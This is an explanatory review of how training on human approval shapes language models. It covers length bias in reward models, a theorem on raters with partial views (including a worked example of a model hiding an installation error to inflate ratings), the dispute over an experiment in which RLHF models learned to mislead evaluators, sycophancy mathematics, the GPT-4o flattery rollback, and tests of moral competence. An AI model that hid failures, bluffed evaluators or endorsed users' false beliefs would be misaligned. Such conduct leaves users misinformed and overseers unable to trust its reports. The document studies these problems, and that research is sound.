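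Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length, which gave the most reward to answers near a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting model beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for ordinary RLHF. The judges were OpenAI models used in place of people, and they may also have favoured longer answers. But length can't be the whole explanation, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of comparisons, even though those answers were longer than the length-trained model's. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty, by discouraging repetition and padding, led the model to write fuller descriptions.

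The bias toward length was hard to remove from the reward model without making it less accurate. Balancing the WebGPT data so that raters' choices no longer favoured longer answers reduced the correlation between score and length from 0.72 to about zero, but it also reduced the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. The model had apparently learned mostly to prefer longer answers from the original data.

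These were 2023 models, but the bias has persisted. *Preference Proxy Evaluations* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested a rule that always prefers the longer answer. It matched people's votes on hard prompts 59.8% of the time, slightly more often than a reward model with 340 billion parameters. The rule scored 46% on questions with checkable answers and only 31% on programming problems, where the longer program was more often wrong. Chatbot Arena now also calculates scores that adjust for style. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* still lists length, an authoritative tone and formatting among the features that models exploit. Agreement with the user's opinion is another such feature, with its own causes.

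### Raters who see only part of what happened

More time doesn't help a rater who can't see the facts that matter. A program that installs software may run hundreds of commands and show the user only a short log. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, prove a theorem about this situation. They assume that raters see part of what happened, form a belief about the rest, and choose between outcomes by the Bradley–Terry formula, using the value they expect each outcome to have.

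Write J for the average true value of a policy's behaviour and J_obs for the average value it appears to have. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which raters overestimate the behaviour, and E⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate it. Then

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻.

With unlimited comparisons, RLHF selects a policy with the highest J_obs. Suppose this policy isn't truly the best, and the truly best policy doesn't have the highest J_obs. Moving from the best policy to the selected one then lowers J but raises J_obs, so E⁺ − E⁻ must increase. Either E⁺ rises, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or E⁻ falls, which they call overjustification, or both.

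Hiding an error message is an example of inflation. Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 to the user if the log shows the error and −6 if the model suppresses it, and not attempting the installation is worth 0. A rater who sees no error message thinks there is a 10% chance that the model hid a failure and a 90% chance that it never tried, so the rater's estimate is −0.6. Suppressing the error therefore raises the rater's estimate from −5 to −0.6, although it lowers the actual value to the user from −5 to −6. With these invented numbers, suppression stops improving the estimate only when the rater thinks the chance of a hidden failure is above 83%.

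Overjustification is harder to recognise because it gives the rater more accurate information. Lang and colleagues describe a PhD student who meets an adviser for an hour each week. The student could summarise the week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour planning. Filling the whole hour with details would give the adviser a better picture of the work but leave no time to plan. A model whose raters distrust short reports has the same incentive to write long ones.

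The theorem gives the direction of the error but not its size. It assumes that what raters see depends in a fixed way on what happened, and that they don't know which policy they are judging. A perfectly rational rater who knew the policy exactly would estimate its average value correctly, which would remove the error. In practice raters know much less. If developers knew what raters believed about the things they couldn't see, they could partly correct the error. In four small simulations, a method with this knowledge found the best policy three times and ordinary RLHF never did. But some information can't be recovered. If a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the model suppressed error messages, developers can't learn how much the user minds the suppression from any number of comparisons.

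### A challenge to Wen's experiment

Missing information also mattered in Wen's experiment. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and concluded that serious bugs may explain much of the result. In the reading task, the reward models received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but not the passage. The model in training received only about the first 500 tokens of the passage. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check these shortened passages, and it rated 86 to 88% of them as insufficient to answer the question.

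If a model can't find the right answer and its reward can't recognise it, training can teach the model little except how to sound convincing. In the earlier example of the rater, this amounts to setting q to zero. When Chandna's group reran the original code, the trained models gave the same letter, always A or always B, for about 98% of questions, which supports this reading of the experiment.

They then repeated the training with the general reward model and gave both models the full passage. They switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, but in Wen's version it had stayed near 50%. To separate the causes, they kept the newer model and the reasoning but shortened the passages again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement depended on access to the full passage. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward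 rose, which suggests the original decline was specific to the older setup.

Wen's group replied that they limited the information on purpose, because real raters often can't check long sources. That fairly describes many raters, and the human evaluators in the experiment couldn't read a whole passage in three minutes. But the evaluators could search the passage for a quotation, which the reward models couldn't do. The published paper doesn't mention the restriction and presents its method as standard RLHF. Its reading results are better evidence about training without access to the facts than about RLHF in general.

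For their rebuttal, Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and used no human evaluators, so they don't know whether the remaining wrong answers, more than a quarter of the total, had become more persuasive. They found smaller faults in the programming task. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a limit of 384 tokens on each program may have encouraged dense code. They did not rerun that task, and they doubt that these faults explain most of the effect, so the programming result remains the stronger part of Wen's evidence. They also accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say that this has happened in deployed systems trained on user feedback.

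In all three settings, the models had about 7 billion parameters and were much less capable than current ones. Current models can solve many of these problems, so they can more often win approval without bluffing, but their mistakes could also be harder to find. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the evaluators' skill or time, so the experiment can't show how much the effect would shrink if experts had an hour for each answer or if raters had software to help them check.

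### When approval and correctness rise together

Chandna's corrected experiment is one case in which training on preferences made answers more accurate, and InstructGPT is another. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on a public test of truthfulness. In tasks where the user supplied all the necessary text, it invented facts 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The comparison overstates RLHF's effect, because InstructGPT had also learned to imitate answers written by contractors, but training for approval clearly didn't cancel the gain.

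Reward models also capture some information about correctness. The best one that Frick and colleagues tested scored 69% at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, where guessing would score about 50%. They then trained copies of one language model using nine reward models and collected 12,190 votes on the results. Reward models better at recognising correct mathematics tended to produce language models that people preferred. Voters were therefore rewarding something related to correctness, even if few of them worked through the mathematics.

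The size of this signal varied with the subject. The same reward model scored 79% on competition mathematics and 59% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that non-experts struggle to answer even with a search engine.

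## Why do models trained on approval side with users who are wrong?

Sycophancy means endorsing a user's stated or implied view because it is the user's, even when it is wrong. A user who writes "I think stress gave me this ulcer, but I'm not sure" has told the chatbot which answer they expect. A sycophantic model blames stress in reply, although it attributes the ulcer to an infection when the user offers no opinion. If a model blames stress regardless of the user's opinion, it is wrong about ulcers but not sycophantic. Tests of sycophancy therefore usually compare a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer to the same question when a mistaken belief is added.

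Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined whether raters' choices could help cause sycophancy. They described each pair of answers in the helpfulness half of Anthropic's public preference dataset by 23 features, including which answer better matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model using only these features predicted 71.3% of the choices left out of its training data, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same dataset. When truthfulness and the other features were equal, raters were more likely to choose the answer that matched the user's beliefs.

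### When training increases agreement

A slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency in a model. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when this happens. As in the three-answer example, they start from the best policy, which weights each answer by exp(k × reward), where k is the strength of optimisation.

Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Let A be 1 if an answer endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it, and let r be the answer's reward. Training then changes the probability of agreement by

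Cov(A, exp(k × r)) / Z,

where Z is the average of exp(k × r) over the starting model's answers. The covariance is positive if agreeing answers tend to have larger weights exp(k × r) than correcting ones, and negative if they tend to have smaller weights. Z is always positive, so agreement rises exactly when the covariance is positive.

Because A is either 0 or 1, the formula simplifies to

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z.

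Here p is the starting probability of agreement, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers.

Suppose the starting model gives the stress answer 20% of the time and the reward model scores that answer 0.405 points above the infection answer. If we set the infection answer's score to zero and k to 5, then m₁ is 7.59, m₀ is 1 and Z is 2.32. The change is 0.2 × 0.8 × 6.59 / 2.32 = 0.45, so the trained model gives the stress answer 65% of the time. The table also shows a starting model that rarely makes this mistake.

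| k | Agreement, starting from 20% | Agreement, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1% |
| 1 | 27% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 65% | 7% |
| 10 | 94% | 37% |

Shapira and colleagues point out that a model confident of the facts changes little, because p(1 − p) is then close to zero. This holds under moderate optimisation, but strong optimisation can still reduce the model's confidence, as the last column shows.

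When k is small, only the difference between the two groups' average rewards matters. When k is large, a few answers with very high scores can outweigh all the others, which may reverse the direction of the change. Best-of-n follows a similar rule, but an answer's weight depends on its rank among the model's answers rather than its score. In the example, best-of-4 returns the stress answer 59% of the time.

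### From raters' choices to a reward gap

If raters choose the stress answer over the infection answer 60% of the time, a reward model learns to score the stress answer 0.405 higher, because ln(60/40) = 0.405. Training on that reward can turn a 60:40 split among raters into 94% agreement in the trained model.

Real prompts have many possible agreeing answers and many correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues pair each agreeing answer with each correcting one, take the log odds that a rater picks the agreeing answer, and average these over all pairs. They prove that if raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula and the reward model learns them perfectly, this average equals the mean reward of the agreeing answers minus that of the correcting ones. If the choices don't fit the formula, the agreeing answers still have a higher mean reward as long as the raters' bias toward them is large enough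 compared with the reward model's average error on these pairs.

The gap can be negative even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons. Suppose they choose most agreeing answers 60% of the time, but one agreeing answer in ten is so fawning that they choose it only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers still win 54% of comparisons, but their average log-odds of winning are 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 4.595 = −0.09. Very light optimisation therefore reduces agreement. Once the optimisation strength k passes about 0.1, agreement rises above its starting level, because training makes the fawning answers rare and the pleasant ones common. At k = 5, a model that began by agreeing 20% of the time agrees 63% of the time, so raters who reject crude flattery can still train a model to flatter subtly.

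Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement. An answer that supports the user may seem kinder, even to a rater who knows the user is wrong. Or the rater may share the user's mistake and choose the answer that matches their own belief. If the second reason matters much, the bias should be strongest when people rate answers to their own questions. This is the researchers' conjecture, which they did not test. It would apply to chatbot users who click a thumbs-up button, but much less to contractors who rate answers to other people's questions.

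### How often reward models favour the error

To see how common such gaps are, Shapira and colleagues took questions with known answers from public collections and added pressure from the user. In each prompt, the user either suggested a wrong answer or disputed the model's first answer and asked if it was sure. For each prompt, the researchers had a model write 64 answers endorsing the user's error and 64 correcting it, then scored all 128 with public reward models.

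The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The share was similar across question sets and reward models, and slightly higher when the user disputed the first answer. Under best-of-n, sycophancy rose with n on the prompts where agreeing answers scored higher and fell on the rest, as the theory predicts. Over the full set of prompts, a model trained with RLHF was also more sycophantic than the model it had started from.

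The reward models therefore favoured the correction on most prompts, and optimising against them improved the answers to those prompts. The 30 to 40% figure also describes reward models, not how often chatbots give in to users, because the researchers had instructed a model to write equal numbers of agreeing and correcting answers.

### A penalty for agreement

One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward of every answer that endorses a false belief. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement:

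λ = (1/k) × ln(m₁/m₀),

or zero if this is negative. In the two-answer example, λ is 0.405, which cancels the stress answer's lead and leaves agreement at 20%. They prove that of all the policies that agree no more often than the starting model, the one this penalty produces is closest in KL divergence to ordinary RLHF, so it gives up as little as possible of whatever else the reward model has taught. It doesn't reduce the sycophancy a model already has.

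A separate penalty for every prompt would take too many resources, so the researchers also describe a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs. They did not train a model with either version, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward.

To penalise a model for endorsing users' mistakes, a developer has to detect both that the user is wrong and that the answer endorses the mistake. Penalising agreement with true beliefs would train the model to disagree with users even when they are right. A developer who could always tell when users were wrong could also reward correct answers directly, so the penalty is most useful where the developer has a reliable answer key for training and wants the model to avoid endorsing mistakes on other questions too.

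Agreement is hard to detect because it can take the form of a hint or a selective choice of facts. Suppose a detector misses one in five of the answers that blame stress. Of the starting model's answers, 80% then correct the user, 16% blame stress and are caught, and 4% blame stress and are missed. With a penalty of 0.405 and k at 10, the trained model still blames stress 76% of the time, nearly always in wording the detector misses, because the detector has become another proxy and training has optimised against it.

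### Does the sycophancy come from preferences?

A model may be sycophantic before developers train it on preferences. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three families of small open models (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3) whose developers had released the model from each stage of training. One test measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in mathematics or medicine when the user pushed back. A second measured how often it agreed with a user's stated opinions on politics, philosophy and language research. A third measured flattery in personal advice, such as accepting the user's framing or avoiding direct guidance. The table gives the average score across the three families.

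| Stage of training | Gives up a correct answer | Agrees with opinions | Flatters in advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68% | 72% | 47% |
| After imitating example answers | 55% | 85% | 78% |
| After preference training | 52% | 89% | 79% |
| Final model | 52% | 93% | 78% |

Most of the increase came when the models learned to imitate example answers. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest later increase was in OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions, which rose from 82% to 93.5% without raters, in a final stage that included rewards for checkable results.

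Yang and colleagues also searched each model's internal activity for a direction associated with sycophancy, then measured how strongly the training data activated it. For every model family, the four datasets that activated it most were collections of example answers. Yang and colleagues describe this result as suggestive but not proof of a cause.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) finds that in three preference datasets, the answers raters preferred were somewhat more validating on average. But ties were common, and the widest margins were often on prompts where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

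These findings are compatible with Shapira's theorem, under which preference training can increase or decrease agreement. If the reward favours the error on a third of prompts and the correction on the rest, the overall change may well be small. Yang's results are evidence against the common assumption that preference training creates most of the sycophancy in a finished model. Preference training could still contribute indirectly, because developers often take example answers from existing models, which may have learned to seek approval. The results also cover only models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. A company that relies more heavily on its users' approval could see a larger effect.

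### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented case of sycophancy in a commercial product is an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

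The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data, each of which had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also thought the thumbs data probably made the shift worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

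A small change in how the reward signals are weighted can have this effect. Suppose the primary signal scores an answer that corrects the user 1 point higher than one that agrees, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score the agreeing answer 2 points higher. If the ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the correcting answer leads by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. If they make up 40%, the agreeing answer leads by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points, and training starts to favor agreement. OpenAI has not published the weights it used or an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings.

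OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before release. Its automatic tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. A small number of ordinary users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style. Nobody had asked them to look specifically for sycophancy.

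OpenAI released the model because users in the trial liked it, and later called this "the wrong call". The company's written rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but it had no way to measure it. The trial could not provide one because it measured users' approval, which the new reward had trained the model to win. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let behaviour problems block a model's release even when its metrics looked good.

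### What flattery does to the people who like it

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied a broader kind of sycophancy, in which a model approves of the user's conduct. If a user says "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies "You did what's right for you", the reply both contradicts and flatters them.

Researchers gave 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, 3,027 requests for advice that people had also answered. They added 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about harmful actions such as forging a signature. The models sided with the writers of the Reddit posts 51% of the time and endorsed the harmful actions 47%.

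For the advice requests, the paper states that models affirmed users "49% more often than humans". This figure is in percentage points. The paper's chart labels each model's bar with the difference from the human rate of 39%, and these differences average 48, so models affirmed the user about 87% of the time. Lee (2026), *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, a Korean explainer on sycophancy, interpreted the figure this way, but Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* took it to mean 49% more likely, which would have given a rate of only 58%.

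These rates exclude answers that neither affirmed nor rejected what the user had done. For the median model, 885 of the 3,027 advice answers remained. When the models gave a verdict, they were far more approving than people, but they usually didn't give one.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, people imagined being in the wrong in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a flattering or critical chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how much the flattering replies changed the average answer on a seven-point scale.

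| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral style | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Flattery reduced participants' willingness to make amends by about 10% in the live chats and by 21 to 28% in the imagined disputes. Making amends included apologising, trying to improve the situation and changing one's own behaviour. In an exploratory analysis of messages participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, against 50% of those who had been flattered.

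Participants nevertheless rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the live chats and the first imagined disputes, they trusted the flattering model 6 to 9% more and were 13% more willing to use it again. Many called it "objective" or "fair". The flattering replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may be part of why they made participants less inclined to apologise.

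The experiments had no neutral group because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap may therefore come from criticism lowering people's confidence rather than flattery raising it. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions after a single conversation, so they don't know whether anyone's relationships suffered. Whether flattery made these people worse off depends partly on what welfare is. But it did make them less willing to repair conflicts, and their ratings showed no sign of a problem.

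Lee's *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (2026) describes an experiment that Hall and Hart published in *Computers in Human Behavior* the same year. Each of 438 participants chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with a chatbot that validated their views, one that challenged them, or a popular chatbot with no special instructions. People enjoyed the validating chatbot more than the challenging one and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt that they had learned more, and they wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth. The popular chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one.

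Feeling that you have learned something is a kind of approval, and the experiment didn't check whether anyone made a better decision. The longer and more thoughtful replies are firmer evidence because they show what people did, not only how they rated the conversation.

### When agreement is right

Agreeing with a user is often correct. For example, a model should change a wrong answer when a user objects to it. Shapira's definition of sycophancy covers only prompts where the user's belief is false. That works for beliefs about ulcers but is harder to apply to a quarrel between friends.

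Lee gives two cases in which a person needs affirmation. Someone who blames themselves for everything may need to hear that a particular event was not their fault, and so may a person in an abusive relationship who has come to doubt their own judgement. A person who has had a terrible day may also want comfort before advice, or instead of it. The majority on a Reddit forum can be mistaken too, although Cheng and colleagues got similar results using the verdicts of paid online workers.

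None of this requires a model to endorse something false. Cheng's first experiment varied the warmth of the replies separately from their verdict, and warmth made no significant difference to whether people thought they were right or wanted to make amends. A chatbot can sympathise with the ulcer patient about a miserable month and still recommend a test for infection. It is harder when kindness seems to require a particular verdict and nobody knows whether that verdict is true, which is usually the case when a chatbot hears one side of a quarrel.

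### How far models have improved

Developers can reduce sycophancy when they measure it. According to Lee, Anthropic announced in December 2025 that its models' sycophancy scores were 70 to 85% lower than those of the previous generation. Instructions also help. In 1,280 simulated conversations with users who held delusions, researchers at Georgia Tech told eight models not to reinforce beliefs just to please the user. The models affirmed the delusions 73.8% less often, and 77% less often when they also checked their answers before sending them. The researchers did not test this with real people.

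The relationship between capability and sycophancy appears to have reversed. Shapira and colleagues note that several earlier studies found larger models to be more sycophantic. In August 2026, however, a study of more than 290,000 answers from 17 models found that more capable models were less sycophantic. The study measured how often each model dropped its original position after the user stated a preference, using questions from 12 areas of everyday advice. According to Lee, the rate ranged from 5% to 56% across the models.

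## Does agreement with human judges show moral competence?

A model that has learned to please people may also learn to give the moral verdicts they expect. Suppose a patient asks a chatbot for help exaggerating some symptoms to get an earlier appointment. The chatbot declines, as most people would agree it should. It may have declined because exaggerating would make other patients wait longer, or because the request contained the word "exaggerate", which often appears in requests people want chatbots to refuse.

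*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, February 2026), by researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities, distinguishes moral performance from moral competence. A model shows moral performance if it gives morally appropriate answers, and moral competence if it gives them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. "You can perform well but not understand," the philosopher Joshua May, a co-author, told his university's news site, UAB Reporter (2026).

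A high rate of agreement with people doesn't distinguish moral competence from reliance on particular words. Suppose a test has 100 cases of deception, and people judge 50 wrong and 50 acceptable. The word "lie" appears in 45 of the wrong cases and 5 of the acceptable ones. A program that condemns every case containing the word will agree with people 90% of the time. If the word appeared in half the cases of each kind, the same program would agree only 50% of the time.

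### What the roadmap proposes

According to UAB Reporter, the roadmap's first objection to existing tests is that models have already encountered them in training. The questions that psychologists and philosophers wrote for people are on the internet, along with commentary on the answers. The researchers therefore want new cases that a model can't answer by resemblance to familiar ones. In one of their examples, artificial insemination creates an unusual family relationship that a model relying on resemblance might mistake for incest.

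Models are also brittle, meaning small changes in a question can change the answer. In one study the roadmap cites, models sometimes gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they had to pick from a list or reply briefly in their own words. The roadmap recommends testing models on each scenario in several wordings and formats.

A third difficulty is that the moral importance of a fact depends on its context. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong, but it is usually fine when you are planning a surprise party. Whether you lie on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. The researchers suggest building scenarios with replaceable parts, some morally relevant and some not. The table applies this method to the patient's request.

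| Change to the request | What a competent chatbot would do |
|---|---|
| The patient asks on a Tuesday instead of a Monday | Still decline |
| The chatbot has to choose "help" or "decline" from a list | Still decline |
| The patient wants to add a real symptom they forgot to mention | Help |
| The patient wants to exaggerate the symptoms to a friend, to hide plans for a surprise party | Help |

Norms also differ between cultures, and the researchers don't think a clever test can solve that problem. They suggest developing tests for particular cultures, which may take a global effort. May doesn't believe current systems have moral competence, but thinks future ones might.

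### Picking out the facts that matter

Researchers have mostly tested the verdicts that language models reach on moral questions. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluated the moral abilities of these models. All but one tested verdicts, and 52 compared the model's answers with a reference answer, often the judgement of crowd workers. Only ten assessed whether a verdict that differed from the reference could still be reasonable. Researchers asked models to justify their verdicts in 33 papers, but did not check in any of them whether the stated reasons had produced the verdict.

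Nearly all the papers also used short written cases that contained little except the morally relevant facts. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing "99% of the work" for the model and testing it on the rest. The writer of such a case leaves out irrelevant details, chooses words like "steal", and ends by asking what somebody should do. An assistant reading through a company's emails has to notice without such help that one message among thousands describes a fraud.

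In *Discerning What Matters*, an earlier experiment, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested this ability, which they call moral sensitivity. They gave six models 12 published cases, such as one about a reviewer deciding whether to criticise a harmful product in public. The models had to list the relevant facts, say how much each mattered and why, reach a conclusion, and name any further information they would want. Members of the public answered the same questions. Another 590 people then compared pairs of answers without being told which came from a model.

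For a second experiment, the researchers wrote 12 new cases, removed morally loaded words and added irrelevant details. The table gives the estimated probability that a judge would think a model had identified the relevant facts better than the member of the public. A dash means the difference from 50% could easily be due to chance.

| Model | Published cases | New cases with irrelevant details |
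|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | – |
| o1 | 56% | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – |

On the published cases, no model did significantly worse than the public at any of the five tasks. On the new cases, three of the six models did worse at identifying relevant facts. All six did about as well as the public at giving reasons and reaching a conclusion.

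The experiment had only 12 cases in each part, and the second part differed from the first in several ways. The models may have done worse because of the irrelevant details, or because they had seen the published cases in training but not the new ones. The researchers also compared the best of several human answers to each case with each model's first answer, which favoured the humans.

The judges' choices were a form of approval, and Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that differences in style may have influenced those choices. The researchers also had professional philosophers answer the new cases, and the judges rated their answers no higher than the public's. Either training in philosophy didn't help with these cases, or the judges couldn't tell that it had.

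### Distracting a model

Later experiments give conflicting results on how easily irrelevant material misleads a model. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short stories about things like a foul smell or a pleasant picnic before moral questions. When the question had an obvious answer, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant stories made Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) an average of 30 percentage points less likely to choose the right action.

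Most of that drop had little to do with unpleasantness, because no model was more than 9 points less likely to act rightly after an unpleasant story than after a neutral one. Emotional tone clearly mattered in another test, though, in which Gemma 3, with 4 billion parameters, judged other people's everyday behaviour. An unpleasant story raised the probability of the verdict "It's wrong" by 48 points compared with no story and 53 points compared with a neutral one.

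Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, reached a more favourable conclusion about eight newer models. They generated 1,000 cases and asked each model to list the morally relevant facts. They then repeated the request after adding one of Shaw's stories, some irrelevant details or an unrelated chat. The added material often changed how many facts a model listed, but the content of the lists stayed much the same, as measured by a program that compares the meanings of texts.

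The two results are compatible. Three of Shaw's four models were small, and on the hit-and-run type of question they had to answer immediately with a letter. A model could also list the same facts every time but weigh them differently when it reaches a verdict, and Kilov's second study didn't measure that weighing.

Comparing a model's lists with each other requires no human judges, but a model that always listed the same wrong facts would pass. Kilov and colleagues rely on earlier comparisons with people to show that models do well on cases without the added material, so their method still partly depends on human approval. Seth Lazar, who worked on both studies, writes in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that moral sensitivity in short texts "basically seems solved". He adds that the test may be too easy, although a weak model with half a billion parameters did worse when the material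 was added.

A harder test may also make models look worse than they are. *MOREBENCH* (2025) was designed to assess how models reach moral decisions as well as what they decide. Philosophers wrote detailed marking criteria for 1,000 cases, and the best models' analyses scored about 60 to 70%. Lazar points out that nobody knew what people would score. His group gave models the instructions the philosophers had received and had them write criteria instead of analyses. The models then scored as high as 89% under the same scoring method. Removing ambiguous criteria from the philosophers' lists also raised the models' original scores, so some of the lost marks were due to faults in the marking scheme.

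### How reward models judge right and wrong

If a reward model has poor moral judgement, training will pass its mistakes on to the policy. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested 27 models that can score answers. Most of the tests checked which of two texts, such as a safe and an unsafe reply, the model scored higher. The paper then compared the results with the models' scores on RewardBench, a standard benchmark of chat, reasoning and safety. These scores were available for 24 of the models.

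Some of these were ordinary reward models, and the others were policies trained with DPO. The table shows the correlation between the models' ranking on RewardBench and their ranking on each new measure.

| Measure | All 24 models | 13 ordinary reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on safety and moral datasets | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Avoiding racial stereotypes | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Avoiding religious stereotypes | 0.52 | 0.70 |
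| Avoiding gender stereotypes | −0.37 | 0.18 |

The correlation of −0.37 is weak evidence that better reward models are more sexist. It could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and it comes mainly from mixing two kinds of model. Ordinary reward models tended to favour gender stereotypes whatever their rank, while the policies showed little preference either way. A high rank on the benchmark therefore doesn't ensure that a reward model avoids gender stereotypes.

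The positive figures also need care. The 0.80 falls to 0.48 among ordinary reward models, and with only 13 of them, that lower figure could also be due to chance. The link with racial and religious stereotypes comes largely from differences between model families, each built on the same base model, and disappears within families.

An average can hide opposite biases. One test gave a model the start of a text and two continuations, one that fitted a stereotype and one that went against it. A model with no preference would choose each about half the time. The table shows the results for Skywork-8B, a widely used reward model.

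| Stereotype about | Pairs | Preferred the continuation against the stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 242 | 36% |
| Profession | 827 | 42% |
| Race | 976 | 57% |
| Religion | 78 | 60% |
| All | 2,123 | 49% |

The model favoured stereotypes about gender and profession and went against those about race and religion, so its overall score was nearly neutral. Results also depend on the test. A second reward model, ArmoRM-8B, showed almost no preference between sentences that differed only in using "he" or "she", but it favoured gender stereotypes about two-thirds of the time in the continuation test.

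### When a new prompt changes the score

The largest effect in the study came from rewording a prompt. To test commonsense morality, Ghazaryan and Dönmez gave each reward model a prompt asking whether the following action was morally acceptable, then had it score descriptions of an acceptable and an unacceptable action as replies. But a description of an action doesn't answer a yes-or-no question, so there is little reason to expect a high score for either one.

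When the researchers changed the prompt to ask for a description of an acceptable action, INF-ORM-70B's accuracy on the same pairs rose from 0.394 to 0.996. This model had the highest RewardBench score of all the models, but it had done worse than random guessing under the original prompt. The other four models that the researchers studied closely also scored at least 0.959 with the new prompt. The researchers concluded that differences between models under the original prompt should not count as differences in ethical judgement.

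A test of morality is therefore a proxy too, and this one had mostly measured how well a description fitted the prompt. The near-perfect score may instead overstate the models' moral competence, because it comes from pairs of short, almost identical texts in which a few words separate the acceptable action from the unacceptable one. On long Reddit posts, the five models scored an acceptable post above an unacceptable one only 55 to 66% of the time, regardless of the prompt.

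### When reliable verdicts are enough

For many uses, a developer may not need to know why a model gives the right verdict. Suppose an online forum uses a model to remove threats, and reviewers check 1,000 randomly chosen decisions. If they find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that the model's error rate is below 0.3%, even if it only matches patterns.

Testing a threat filter by its agreement with human reviewers works only while new posts resemble the ones the reviewers checked. People who want to get threats past the filter will write posts that look different, and an assistant that handles many kinds of work will meet situations nobody has tested. The roadmap argues that moral competence is "likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale", so even someone who cares only about verdicts has a reason to look for competence.

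Another argument for relying on verdicts is that we also judge people by their conduct. A hospital doesn't ask a nurse for a theory of ethics, and Lazar notes that someone can be terrible at moral reasoning and still be disposed to do the right thing. People's judgements may also be less steady than they seem. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and lawnmower noise made them less so, though critics dispute such findings.

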